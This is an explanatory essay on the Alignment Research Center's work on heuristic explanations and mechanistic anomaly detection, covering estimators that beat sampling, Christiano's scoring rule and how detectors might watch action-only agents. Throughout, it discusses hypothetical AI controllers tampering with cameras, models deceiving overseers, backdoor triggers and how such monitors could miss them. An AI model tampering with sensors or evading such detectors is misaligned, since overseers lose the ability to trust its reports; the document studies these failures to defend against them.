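The gliders were easy because we already knew about them. Nobody knows the equivalent for a large language model, so researchers would need an automatic way to find it. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano divides ARC's plan into three steps: defining an explanation, finding explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether they cover particular cases. He had some intuition for why defining and checking should be possible but "no simple intuitive story" for finding, the step he called the natural candidate for "the main technical risk".

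The explanation of a behaviour can be larger than the system that produces it. In the Game of Life, about 200 bits are enough to state the rules, but explaining some correlation might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells. This is a problem for one hopeful argument about finding explanations, which assumes that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. If that were generally true, perhaps a search could build up the explanation alongside the model during training, with each small change to the weights requiring only a small change to the explanation.

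Gliders suggest a way around this. They cause a noticeable correlation only because they often form by chance in the model's random grid. So a search that tries random arrangements of cells should also find gliders, using about as much computation as the model uses to simulate the grid. Christiano conjectured that this holds more widely, so that finding an explanation never takes much more computation than finding and running the model. At the time, the conjecture had no clear counterexamples but little positive support. Gliders are small and common, but a network could also rely on structure that took a long training run to produce, which a brief random search would be unlikely to find.

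Sceptics might suspect that ARC has just relabelled the whole difficulty of alignment as "finding explanations". Christiano replies that a formal definition of an explanation would make finding one a well-posed search problem, which is progress over not knowing how to define what we want. This seems right, but it depends on having the definition. ARC had only partial versions of one in 2022, and its work in 2024 didn't complete it.

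The problem also overlaps with ordinary interpretability. Suppose a predictor had a single neuron that was active when it predicted a real person in front of the camera and inactive when it predicted that someone would tamper with the picture. Finding that neuron would be most of the work of explaining why the model predicts faces. Christiano doesn't expect networks to be so tidy, but thinks an explanation would require finding the same information however the network encodes it. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't need its explanations to make sense to people. Its standard may be stricter in another way, though, because an explanation that satisfies a human expert might not qualify as a valid heuristic argument.

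Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is another way to formalise an explanation. It tests a hypothesis, which someone must supply, about which parts of a computation matter. Researchers replace internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. In the two-unit network, they could give $b$ its value from an unrelated input. The mean product would fall from 1 to 0, which would refute any hypothesis that the shared input is irrelevant. If they took $b$ only from inputs with the same $x$, the mean would stay at 1. In the post that introduced mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano said causal scrubbing might play the same role in the plan as heuristic arguments, but he expected the two to run into similar difficulties.

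### Estimates that compete with sampling

For several years ARC had no good way to tell whether its explanations were improving. In 2025 it adopted the more measurable goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs.

Knowing the reason for an output matters for safety because sampling is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose that a program labels an output catastrophic only if it meets three separate conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, so random testing would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

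The Alignment Research Center calls its target the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ sets the question and $x$ is a random input. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation $\pi$ of at most roughly the same size as $\theta$, such that

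$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \;\leq\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and the estimator may use only about as much computation as those runs would. The question $c$ is included because otherwise the explanation could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. There are many possible questions, so the explanation doesn't have room to list all the answers.

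The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must not extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a rough argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because nothing has yet shown that the other inputs behave the same way. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation must exist, and the estimator should change its answer only once it has that explanation. Causal scrubbing probably isn't mechanistic in this sense, since in practice researchers judge a hypothesis by the results on sampled inputs.

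This strictness makes sense for a model that might deceive its overseers. Such a model could behave well on every input they try, so the estimate has to come from what the weights do.

ARC's main success so far is with randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used an improved form of cumulant propagation. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, each $n$ units wide, and a small enough target error, this method can reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU networks agreed with the theory.

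In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order, although the theory predicts they would do better than sampling again in wider networks. They did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples would take, Wu and colleagues kept the relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

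These results show that one can sometimes learn more from a network's weights than from running it, which was far from obvious, but they are still a long way from explaining what a trained model does. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no normal reason for good behaviour to record. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. The method would need some form of advice, updated with each training step, to identify them.

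*Competing with sampling* therefore includes a version of the principle in which one algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation in about the time it takes to train the model. ARC also has a defensive reason to monitor training, since a finished network may contain hidden structure that no analysis can find. For the random case, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

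### Where this leaves anomaly detection at ARC

In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations to detect anomalies. By mid-2026, that work was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studied why models perform well in the first place, according to the Alignment Research Center post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* by Mike Winer, one of the researchers behind the MLP result. Winer lists five ingredients of ARC's plan, and mechanistic anomaly detection is the only one marked "(Optional)". He writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provide serious evidence for it.

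Winer writes in a personal capacity and says many colleagues remain optimistic. But Winer's assessment is hard to dismiss, because Winer also thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well only as a strategy) and reward hacking. That gives Winer a strong reason to pursue any promising approach.

Christiano's later post, *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, is consistent with this. It describes a plan that rests on two bets. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but puts the odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable at less than 50-50. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In a reply to a reader, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks,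 and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, its collection of very small ones, would be "a huge milestone".

ARC now mainly wants to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new conditions, and then to train it against those predictions. Christiano still thinks explanations could help developers reward models according to the causes of what they observe, which is close to the original idea. But ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all seems to be the bottleneck.

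Predicting behaviour would serve much of the purpose of anomaly detection. Overseers could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and Christiano expects the estimate to spike when a model starts trying to take over. The exception is a takeover that an investigation would not detect. To handle that case, overseers would have to ask about the causes of their observations, such as the diamond itself rather than its appearance on camera. Christiano has some ideas about how to do that but calls them "far from a complete story".

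## How does the detector decide that an output is abnormal?

A detector with a good explanation of a model's behaviour on trusted data still needs a rule for deciding whether that explanation covers a new output. Christiano proposed such a rule in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post that introduced mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

The quantity to explain is still the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, where $x^*$ is the new input, $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average of $f$ on the trusted set $D$, and $f$ might measure how clearly a forecast shows a safe diamond. The detector has to determine how much of this deviation comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$.

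*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* sets up the task in much the same way. It adds that developers may have untrusted inputs while building the detector, but no labels marking the anomalous ones. With labels, they could train a classifier.

The choice of $f$ limits what the detector monitors. If $f$ concerns only the diamond, the model can start forecasting the weather outside the vault in a completely new way without setting off an alarm, as long as this doesn't affect its forecast of the diamond.

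### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

In a 2023 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, Mark Xu of ARC explained ordinary anomaly detection with a widget factory. The owner doesn't know exactly what a bad widget looks like but knows that the average one is fine, so they measure every widget and reject any that are several standard deviations from the average on a couple of measurements. MAD also relies on the usual case being fine, but it checks whether the model reached its output in the usual way. If a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, the input is unusual, but Xu wouldn't want an alarm because the model is still adding in the same way.

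A made-up example shows how the two approaches can disagree. Let $f(x) = u(x) + v(x)$, where $u$ and $v$ are separate computations inside the model. On $D$ they vary independently around 0, $u$ with a variance of 1 and $v$ with a variance of 0.0005, so $u$ alone explains about 99.95% of the variance of $f$. Suppose that $f(x^*) = 3$. The usual computation, $u$, produced the whole deviation if $u = 3$ and $v = 0$, and none of it if $u = 0$ and $v = 3$. A widget inspector might still reject the first case, because $u$ is three standard deviations from its average.

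We can test whether $v$ matters by replacing it with its average on $D$, which is 0, and checking how much of the output the explanation still accounts for. In a comment under the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano describes leaving a mechanism out of an explanation in roughly this way. Without $v$, the explanation still accounts for nearly everything on $D$, but it accounts for none of the new output, where $u = 0$ and $v = 3$.

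The reasons for an output have to be mechanistic, which for Christiano means based on the model's weights and the inputs it receives. He sets aside teleological explanations, such as that a predictor forecasts a diamond because training rewarded accurate forecasts. That explanation would apply equally well to an accurate forecast of a fake diamond, so the detector couldn't use it to distinguish the two.

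A mechanistic explanation could in principle distinguish very similar cases. Christiano argues that the explanation should fail even if a robber's fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances don't move them. Here the disturbance was enormous, and the arrangement survived only because someone engineered the replacement to match.

### Scoring the worst plausible case

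In practice, developers won't know which of a model's reasons are bad. A network may have a thousand heuristics for why images stay the same over time, and some might amount to predicting that the camera will be tampered with. Choosing $D$ carefully doesn't completely remove these heuristics. Even if no trusted example involves tampering, tampering may have had a small chance of occurring in the situations the examples came from, so the best explanation of the model's behaviour would include it.

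Christiano's rule therefore doesn't require developers to identify the bad reasons. They only have to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for at most a small share, $\varepsilon$, of the effect on $D$. In the simplest version, the effect is that the diamond appears safe, and each time it happens for exactly one of $N$ reasons, which have probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$. Christiano calls a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the effect:

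$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

Any such set could be the complete set of good reasons. When the diamond appears safe on a new input, the detector finds how much of the effect each plausibly good set explains and takes the lowest answer as the score:

$$\text{score}(x^*) = \min_{S \text{ plausibly good}} \big(\text{fraction of the effect on } x^* \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big).$$

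The score is a minimum over all the plausibly good sets because developers can't tell which one is the true set of good reasons. If they are right about $\varepsilon$, the true set is one of these sets, so the good reasons explain at least as much of the new case as the score indicates. A high score is therefore reassuring, but a low score doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because it may come from one of the other sets.

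Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of the situations that $D$ represents, for the five reasons below, and the forecast shows a theft in the other 10%. The last three columns show how the detector classifies a new case in which the diamond appears safe for each reason.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | Share of the effect | $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |
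|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to break in | 0.50 | 55.6% | pass | pass | pass |
| The lock holds | 0.30 | 33.3% | pass | pass | pass |
| The alarm scares off the thief | 0.09 | 10.0% | pass | pass | pass |
| The shutter stops the thief | 0.0095 | 1.06% | pass | pass | flag |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.0005 | 0.056% | pass | flag | flag |

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a plausibly good set must account for at least $0.999 \times 0.90 = 0.8991$, so it can leave out reasons with a total probability of at most 0.0009. Only two sets qualify, the set of all five reasons and the set of all of them except tampering. If the diamond appears safe because someone tampered with the camera, the set without tampering explains none of the effect, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the forecast. If the shutter stopped the thief, both sets include that reason, so the score is 1 and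 the forecast passes.

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a set can leave out up to 0.018, which is enough to exclude the shutter as well as tampering. The detector still catches tampering, but it now raises a false alarm whenever the shutter works, about one in 95 cases where the diamond appears safe. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ is worse, because a set can then leave out only 0.00009, so every plausibly good set includes tampering and the detector doesn't flag it.

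Any $\varepsilon$ from about 0.0006 to 0.0105 gives the right verdict for all five reasons. But developers wouldn't have the labels in the left-hand column, so they couldn't read this range off a table. It makes sense for them to err on the high side, because a value somewhat too high only causes false alarms, while one too low lets tampering through.

### From a list of reasons to a real explanation

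Christiano acknowledges that real explanations won't divide up so neatly. Xu told Filan that a model probably won't have a list of distinct mechanisms, only layers of them that constantly interact. The general version of the rule therefore uses sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore the rest. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it explains $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on $D$. The score is the smallest part of the new effect that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for.

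In a version Xu described, the detector looks for an argument that explains 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but fails to explain the new case. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the argument that ignores $v$ meets this standard, so the detector would flag the case where $v$ produced the whole deviation. If $u$ had contributed 2 and $v$ had contributed 1, the score would have been about 0.67. Developers would then need to choose a threshold.

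Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, suspected that the detector would be a second AI, which might need a third AI to check it. Christiano replied that the detector only has to search for an explanation, and then for a sub-explanation that works on the trusted set but fails on the new input. Both searches are problems in NP, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is hard, so developers wouldn't have to trust whatever found the solution.

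This is a good answer for alarms, because one failing sub-explanation is enough to justify an alarm. It is less convincing when an output passes, because passing requires that no such sub-explanation exists. A weak search could miss one, and $N$ separable mechanisms have $2^N$ possible subsets to consider.

More recent work keeps Christiano's question but replaces the formal explanation with something easier to compute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far examples from a trusted set can account for a model's output, and treats an output they can't account for as a sign of an anomaly. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour on one input depends on particular other examples. This avoids having to find an explanation in ARC's sense, but gives up the argument that good reasons must explain at least as much as the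 score.

### Why the sets must not cherry-pick

Christiano's rule works only if there are limits on what counts as a reason. Suppose the detector could replace "nobody tries to break in" with "nobody tries to break in, except in the current case". The new version explains almost all the same cases on $D$, so a set that includes it instead of the original is still plausibly good. But it doesn't explain the current case, which therefore gets a score of 0. The same change works for any input, so the detector would flag everything.

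Christiano therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, rather than like training a classifier that is free to label individual cases as good or bad. In the SmartVault example, dropping the lock means dropping it everywhere and losing a third of the effect, so the detector can't drop it just to make one awkward case look suspicious.

The detector can raise false alarms if the diamond can appear safe for too many different legitimate reasons. Christiano imagines that $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and that a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion types of object permanence, keep the diamond on camera. Suppose that on some input the diamond appears safe because of one of these types. That type accounts for only a billionth of the effect, so a plausibly good set can leave it out, and the detector can't distinguish it from tampering. This is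 true of every type, so in this extreme case the detector would flag every safe-looking forecast.

More generally, with $N$ disjoint reasons, each reason the detector flags accounts for at most $\varepsilon$ of the effect, so false alarms can make up at most $N\varepsilon$ of the safe-looking cases on the trusted distribution. This limit is useful when $N$ is 5, but when $N$ is a billion and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, $N\varepsilon$ equals 1 and every safe-looking case could be a false alarm.

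To get around this, Christiano suggests making $\varepsilon$ smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or having the AI propose a distribution of plans that uses the various reasons in roughly their normal proportions. With such a distribution, a sub-explanation could fail on a large part of it only by leaving out many reasons at once, which would exceed the $\varepsilon$ limit. Christiano expects false alarms in familiar situations to be mild and manageable, but this depends on how finely a real explanation would divide up a model's behaviour, which nobody knows yet.

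A theorem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar limit for a related problem. It concerns a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a particular input called the trigger. The attacker chooses a function that answers 0 or 1, along with a distribution of inputs. The trigger is a random draw from that distribution. The attacker then changes the function's answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

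Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably win if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, and can't otherwise. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the functions can do this on $d$ equally likely inputs, flipping the answer on one of them gives another ordinary function in the class. The more freely the functions' answers can vary from input to input, the rarer bad behaviour has to be before anyone can detect it.

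The paper also includes a simple detector that does look at mechanisms. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and returns the answer stored at the "leaf" the input reaches. If each test checks one bit of a random string, a leaf that takes 20 tests to reach handles only about one input in a million. An attacker who can change very few answers will almost always have to send the trigger to a deep leaf. The defender can therefore check how deep the input went, which takes no longer than running the tree once. The leaves serve as disjoint reasons, for which a neural network has no equally convenient counterpart. False alarms are rare because the tree has a limited number of leaves.

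### False alarms when the situation stays the same

Xu described a simpler procedure to Filan. Developers list every mechanism that was active on the trusted set, and the detector flags any output that uses a mechanism not on the list. People then examine each flagged case carefully and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to the list.

Xu argues that this needn't cause many false alarms if new inputs come independently from the same distribution as the trusted set. A harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million inputs would probably appear in a trusted set of a million examples. The false-alarm rate should therefore be about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trusted examples, and developers can lower it by collecting more. A million examples would still mean about a thousand false alarms in every billion outputs.

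For some detectors, a bound on the false alarm rate is easy to prove. Suppose a detector gives every input an anomaly score, using a method that developers fixed before they drew the trusted examples, and flags a new input only if it scores higher than all $n$ trusted examples. If the new input comes from the same source as the trusted examples, each of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one sets off an alarm with probability at most $1/(n+1)$.

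A list of separate mechanisms doesn't have the same guarantee. The chance that a mechanism with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ trusted examples and then appears on the next input is $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most about $0.37/n$. That agrees with Xu's estimate for one rare mechanism, but the probabilities add up across mechanisms. With a million trusted examples and a thousand rare mechanisms, the false-alarm rate could reach about 0.04%. With the same number of examples and a billion equally likely mechanisms, about 99.9% of new inputs would use one that isn't on the list.

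Filan raised a version of this concern, noting that even if the world doesn't change, strange things occasionally happen in it, such as an attempted coup that an AI journalist has never had to cover. Xu replied that an AI that copes well with a strange story is probably using the same general methods as before, such as describing what its cameras show. If it started to make things up instead, that would be a new mechanism. This seems plausible for many tasks, but it means that the $1/n$ estimate relies on the model having a manageable number of general mechanisms, not just on having a large trusted set.

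### What the trusted set must satisfy

The main requirement is that bad reasons account for at most $\varepsilon$ of the effect on the distribution that $D$ represents. The detector can't check this, because it treats whatever is common on $D$ as normal. If developers unknowingly included tampering in a tenth of the safe-looking examples, the detector would pass tampering as easily as it passes the alarm in the table.

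Checking examples one by one is impractical when $\varepsilon$ is very small. If developers examine 3,000 randomly chosen safe-looking cases and find no tampering, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases involve tampering. To support an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion in the same way, they would have to examine about three billion cases. These figures also assume that the checks would notice any tampering, which developers can't take for granted with a very capable AI. For a very small $\varepsilon$, they would need some independent reason to think that tampering was nearly impossible when they collected the data.

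Xu admitted to Filan that it is complicated to know whether a trusted set is clean, especially if the AI is always trying to make it look as if the diamond is there. One idea is to start with a policy whose weights are still random. It can't do anything coherent enough to hack all the sensors, so if the diamond appears safe, it probably is. Developers could then check whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason under the trained policy. But a random policy wouldn't do much to protect the diamond either, so its successes may not include the defences that a useful policy would need.

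The trusted set must also be varied enough that each good reason developers want to allow accounts for more than $\varepsilon$ of the effect. The shutter did not meet this threshold when $\varepsilon$ was 0.02. Adding more break-ins that the shutter stops would fix the problem, but those cases are harder to verify, because a thief who has got past the lock and the alarm may have been able to reach the camera.

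Xu's estimate of the false-alarm rate also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as $D$. Catching tampering doesn't depend on this in the same way. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that failures too rare to find by random testing can become much more likely when a model's inputs change. Under Christiano's rule, a reason that was rare on $D$ stays suspicious however common it later becomes, so a sudden increase in tampering would produce many alarms. A good defence that was rare on $D$ and later became common would also produce many alarms, all of them false.

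Developers also need a new trusted set to use new sensors. If they add a sixth camera to a vault that had five, the detector's standard of normality still covers only the original five. Xu suggests using those five to confirm that the diamond is safe in a fresh set of examples, then using these examples to define what is normal for all six. This works if the changes are gradual. If developers replaced every camera at once, they would have no trusted sensors left to check the new examples.

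## What would the detector watch in an agent that outputs only actions?

A detector needs a function $f$ whose values it can explain. For a predictor, $f$ is easy to choose because the forecast already contains the picture of a diamond that overseers look for. An end-to-end vault controller outputs commands such as "close the shutter", which don't show a diamond. Developers have to connect the command to something that can look good or bad before they can ask whether it looks good for the normal reason.

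Developers could apply the detector to an agent that outputs only actions in at least four ways. Let $g$ be the policy, which maps an observation $o$ to a command $a$, let $h$ be a predictor that forecasts footage from $o$ and $a$, and let $c$ classify whether footage shows a diamond. Developers could attach the detector to the whole chain, so that $f(o) = c(h(o, g(o)))$. They could leave out the policy and treat the command as an input, so that $f(o,a) = c(h(o,a))$. They could use whatever the policy computes when it rates a command. Or they could score the policy's output directly, by the reward that follows, by the output of a catastrophe classifier, or by whether a trusted model would have sent the same command.

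### Two controllers that send the same commands

Two hypothetical controllers help to compare these options. They guard identical vaults, and in any given situation both send the same command. The first controller's internal activity encodes what each available command would do in the vault and what the camera would then show, and it sends the command whose predicted footage looks best. The second has learned which command to send in each situation, and nothing in its activity encodes what a command will do.

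On the trusted set, electrical interference sometimes spoils the picture. Both controllers restart the camera, the live picture returns, and the diamond is still there. One night a thief drills through the roof. The drill causes the same interference but also lowers the voltage. Both controllers send the restart command again, but at low voltage the restart disables the camera, and the screen freezes on its last frame. That frame still shows the diamond after the thief takes it.

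The forecasting controller restarted the camera because it predicted the stuck screen. The other controller restarted it because of interference, just as it did on the trusted set. The table shows what a working detector should conclude in each position, based on reasoning about the example rather than an experiment. These conclusions assume that the separate predictor and any facts about the vault in the explanation cover the low-voltage fault, but that the catastrophe detector misses it.

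| What the detector watches | Where a forecast could come from | Forecasting controller | Learned-response controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, predictor and classifier | The separate predictor | flag | flag |
| Predictor and classifier only | The separate predictor | flag | flag |
| The policy's own rating of the command | The policy | flag | pass |
| The command, scored by later reward | Learned facts in the explanation | flag | flag |
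| The command, scored by a catastrophe detector | The catastrophe detector | flag | pass |
| The command, compared with a trusted model's | The trusted model, if the task needs one | probably flag | probably pass |

### Why a command was sent and why it worked

The second column matters because a policy's weights can explain why it sent a command, but not why the command succeeded. For the learned-response controller, the full explanation of the restart is that there was interference, which triggers a restart. The screen kept showing a diamond because of the camera's electronics, which the policy's weights contain no information about. A predictor, by contrast, computes the command's consequences inside $f$. To forecast the footage, it has to compute that low voltage makes the restart fail and that the failed restart leaves the screen stuck, and an explanation of the forecast can include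 each step.

Training also affects the two kinds of model differently. Suppose a moth is circling the diamond when the screen sticks. The controller's reward depends only on whether a diamond is visible, so the stuck screen doesn't change its reward and gives training no error to correct. A predictor that forecast a moving moth would be wrong about thousands of pixels, and training would correct it.

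One of Christiano's toy problems, in the Alignment Research Center post that introduced MAD, has the same structure. One network turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image, and a second network detects whether there is a square near the centre. When there is a square, it is usually because the bits specified one, but occasionally four unrelated lines happen to form one. A detector that watches both networks might distinguish these cases, because the first network draws the images differently. Studying whoever chose the bits might not help, since they could have chosen them at random both times.

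### Adding a predictor

In the interview with Filan, Xu first proposed watching the whole chain of policy, predictor and classifier. Filan asked what would happen if the devil appeared and the only way to keep the diamond was to beat the devil at chess. The policy would have to think about something completely new, which might set off an alarm even though the plan was good. Xu hoped this might not count as a new mechanism, but called the hope "kind of iffy" without a clear definition of a mechanism. Xu's alternative was to leave out the policy and give its command to the predictor as an input. The detector would then check only whether the command leads to a diamond on camera for the normal reasons.

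A detector that leaves out the policy always gives the same verdicts on two controllers that send the same commands, because $f$ contains nothing else about them. This helps with agents trained end to end, since the agent doesn't need to represent any predictions. But such a detector misses changes in how a policy chooses its commands, which matter for catching an agent that acts against its overseers.

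The second option doesn't require an agent. Xu gave Filan an example in which a robber is coming and a predictor uses the positions of five levers to predict the readings of two sensors. Turning on the first three levers builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor directly, and the fifth turns on the other. Each lever costs a dollar to turn on. Of the 32 possible settings, 11 make both sensors report a diamond, but 7 of those don't build the wall. The cheapest uses only the fourth and fifth levers, so a random search for a cheap plan will tend to tamper with the sensors. A random search involves no reasoning that could be examined, so the only evidence of tampering is in how the predictor computes the sensor readings from the lever positions.

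But the predictor has to represent why the sensors look good. A weak predictor might learn only that a restart is usually followed by a picture of a diamond, and the detector would then fail to flag the stuck screen. Christiano seems to anticipate this in another toy problem, where a model has to forecast sensor readings from a robot's planned moves. The robot pushes rocks around a grid, and a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. He expects the model would probably need extra training targets, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how the environment works. Developers can easily record that for a small grid, but not for a real vault.

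One of ARC's ideas for distinguishing tampering from unfamiliar defences also needs a predictor. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Overseers delete some of the agent's planned actions and check whether the forecast becomes incoherent, for example if one camera shows the diamond and another doesn't. If they had only a policy and its list of commands, they would have no forecast to check.

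### "Neither"

Filan saw a difficulty with relying on a predictor. A single large network trained end to end doesn't come with a separate part for evaluating plans. Developers would have to either find that part inside the network, which seems to require much of the understanding of mechanisms they were hoping to gain, or build the agent with separate parts from the start. Filan asked which of these Xu had in mind.

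Xu answered "neither". If the policy uses some prediction of the future to choose an action, overseers could evaluate the action with a predictor of their own. Their predictor could differ from the policy's as long as it was at least as good. Xu then asked how anyone would know that it was at least as good, and had no answer beyond pointing to ELK. Xu also said that this hope wasn't "particularly plausible" and suggested moving on.

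This is a large concession. Suppose the forecasting controller knows about the low-voltage fault but the overseers' predictor doesn't. The predictor forecasts that the restart will bring back a live picture of a safe diamond. That is a normal reason for the footage to look good, so the detector passes the command. Checking the forecast afterwards might not reveal the mistake, because the screen does show a diamond. The overseers would have to find out what the controller knew to discover what their predictor had missed, and MAD was supposed to avoid that problem.

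Xu's suggestion also assumes that the policy makes predictions, but the learned-response controller has no internal forecast for an outside predictor to match. Training can try an enormous number of commands and keep whatever works, so the resulting policy could exploit a fault that neither the policy nor any other model represents. The overseers' predictor would therefore have to represent everything that trial and error can exploit. Training it on the same episodes as the policy would be a sensible start, since both models would learn from the same evidence, but it wouldn't guarantee that the predictor learned enough.

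The betting procedure of Richens and colleagues might recover a predictor from a very general agent, with the predictor's quality depending on the agent's competence. But a vault controller with a single goal probably isn't general enough.

Filan pointed out that a separate system trained to predict might only look like a predictor while trying to fool its overseers. Xu agreed that the simplest version of the plan assumes a harmless predictor, and thought this assumption unrealistic in various cases.

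### The policy's own rating

Xu also framed the detector's question as why the AI thought an action was good, which requires no outside predictor. If the agent has some internal criterion for choosing between commands, $f$ could be that criterion's rating of the command the agent sends.

For the forecasting controller, this is the most attractive option. The controller normally rates the restart highly because it predicts that a live picture of the diamond will return, but on the night of the theft it does so because it predicts that the screen will stick. The detector can flag this difference without any information about cameras. Because the forecast is the agent's own, there is also no gap between the agent's knowledge and that of the overseers' predictor. But someone has to find the rating inside the network, which is the problem in the first half of Filan's question. The forecast also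 has to include the fact that the screen is stuck, not just the picture it will show.

Many policies output something that looks like a rating, such as the Sokoban agent's score for each action. A detector could check what caused the chosen command to get the highest score. In the learned-response controller, the cause is the interference, as it was on the trusted set, so the detector identifies the cause correctly but passes the command and misses the theft.

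Christiano considers a related idea in the Alignment Research Center post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, for cases where a predictor can't tell tampering from success. Developers would first make their sensors so robust that randomly chosen actions almost never defeat them. If a system still proposed plans that defeated them, it would presumably be aiming to do so, and that aim might be detectable in the proposer even if the tampering wasn't detectable in the predictor. Christiano thinks the main obstacle is the second step, detecting the aim. If a predictor can forecast apparent success without telling tampering from real success, a proposer may be able to find plans that appear to succeed without telling them apart either.

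A learned response is a plausible example. Suppose that a controller has 100 possible commands and that only one sequence of four disables the camera. A random sequence of four commands would do this once in 100 million tries. But over 300 million random tries in training, there is about a 95% chance that the controller would produce the sequence, and if the footage looked good, training would strengthen it. The finished policy could send the four commands as a learned response. All the searching would have happened during training, so nothing in the policy's activity would need to represent an aim to tamper. Monitoring the training run might not reveal it either, since the record would show only that the sequence had earned a reward.

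### Scoring the output by reward

Reward is available for any agent trained end to end, whether or not it makes predictions. Developers could define $f$ as the reward that follows a command and ask why it is usually high. But the reward depends on what the command does in the world, which the policy's weights don't describe.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses this problem. If an agent runs code, searches the web or talks to people, an explanation of its success has to cover why the code runs properly, what is on the web and how people behave. While Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation should contain as much knowledge of these things as the model has. But ARC also wanted to explain why the model really succeeds, not why it believes it will succeed, and Matolcsi never understood how to reconcile the two. The problem is especially clear for the learned-response controller,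 which knows nothing about what a restart does. An explanation limited to its knowledge couldn't distinguish a live picture from a stuck screen.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC gives a more definite answer. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives correct answers. ARC would use machine learning to find these facts alongside the explanation of the network itself. It would aim to learn everything about the environment needed to predict the agent's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The agent learned from the same loss, so this should capture at least everything the agent could have learned. The researcher is fairly confident about the approach, but says that it isn't ARC's main focus and that ARC couldn't test it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

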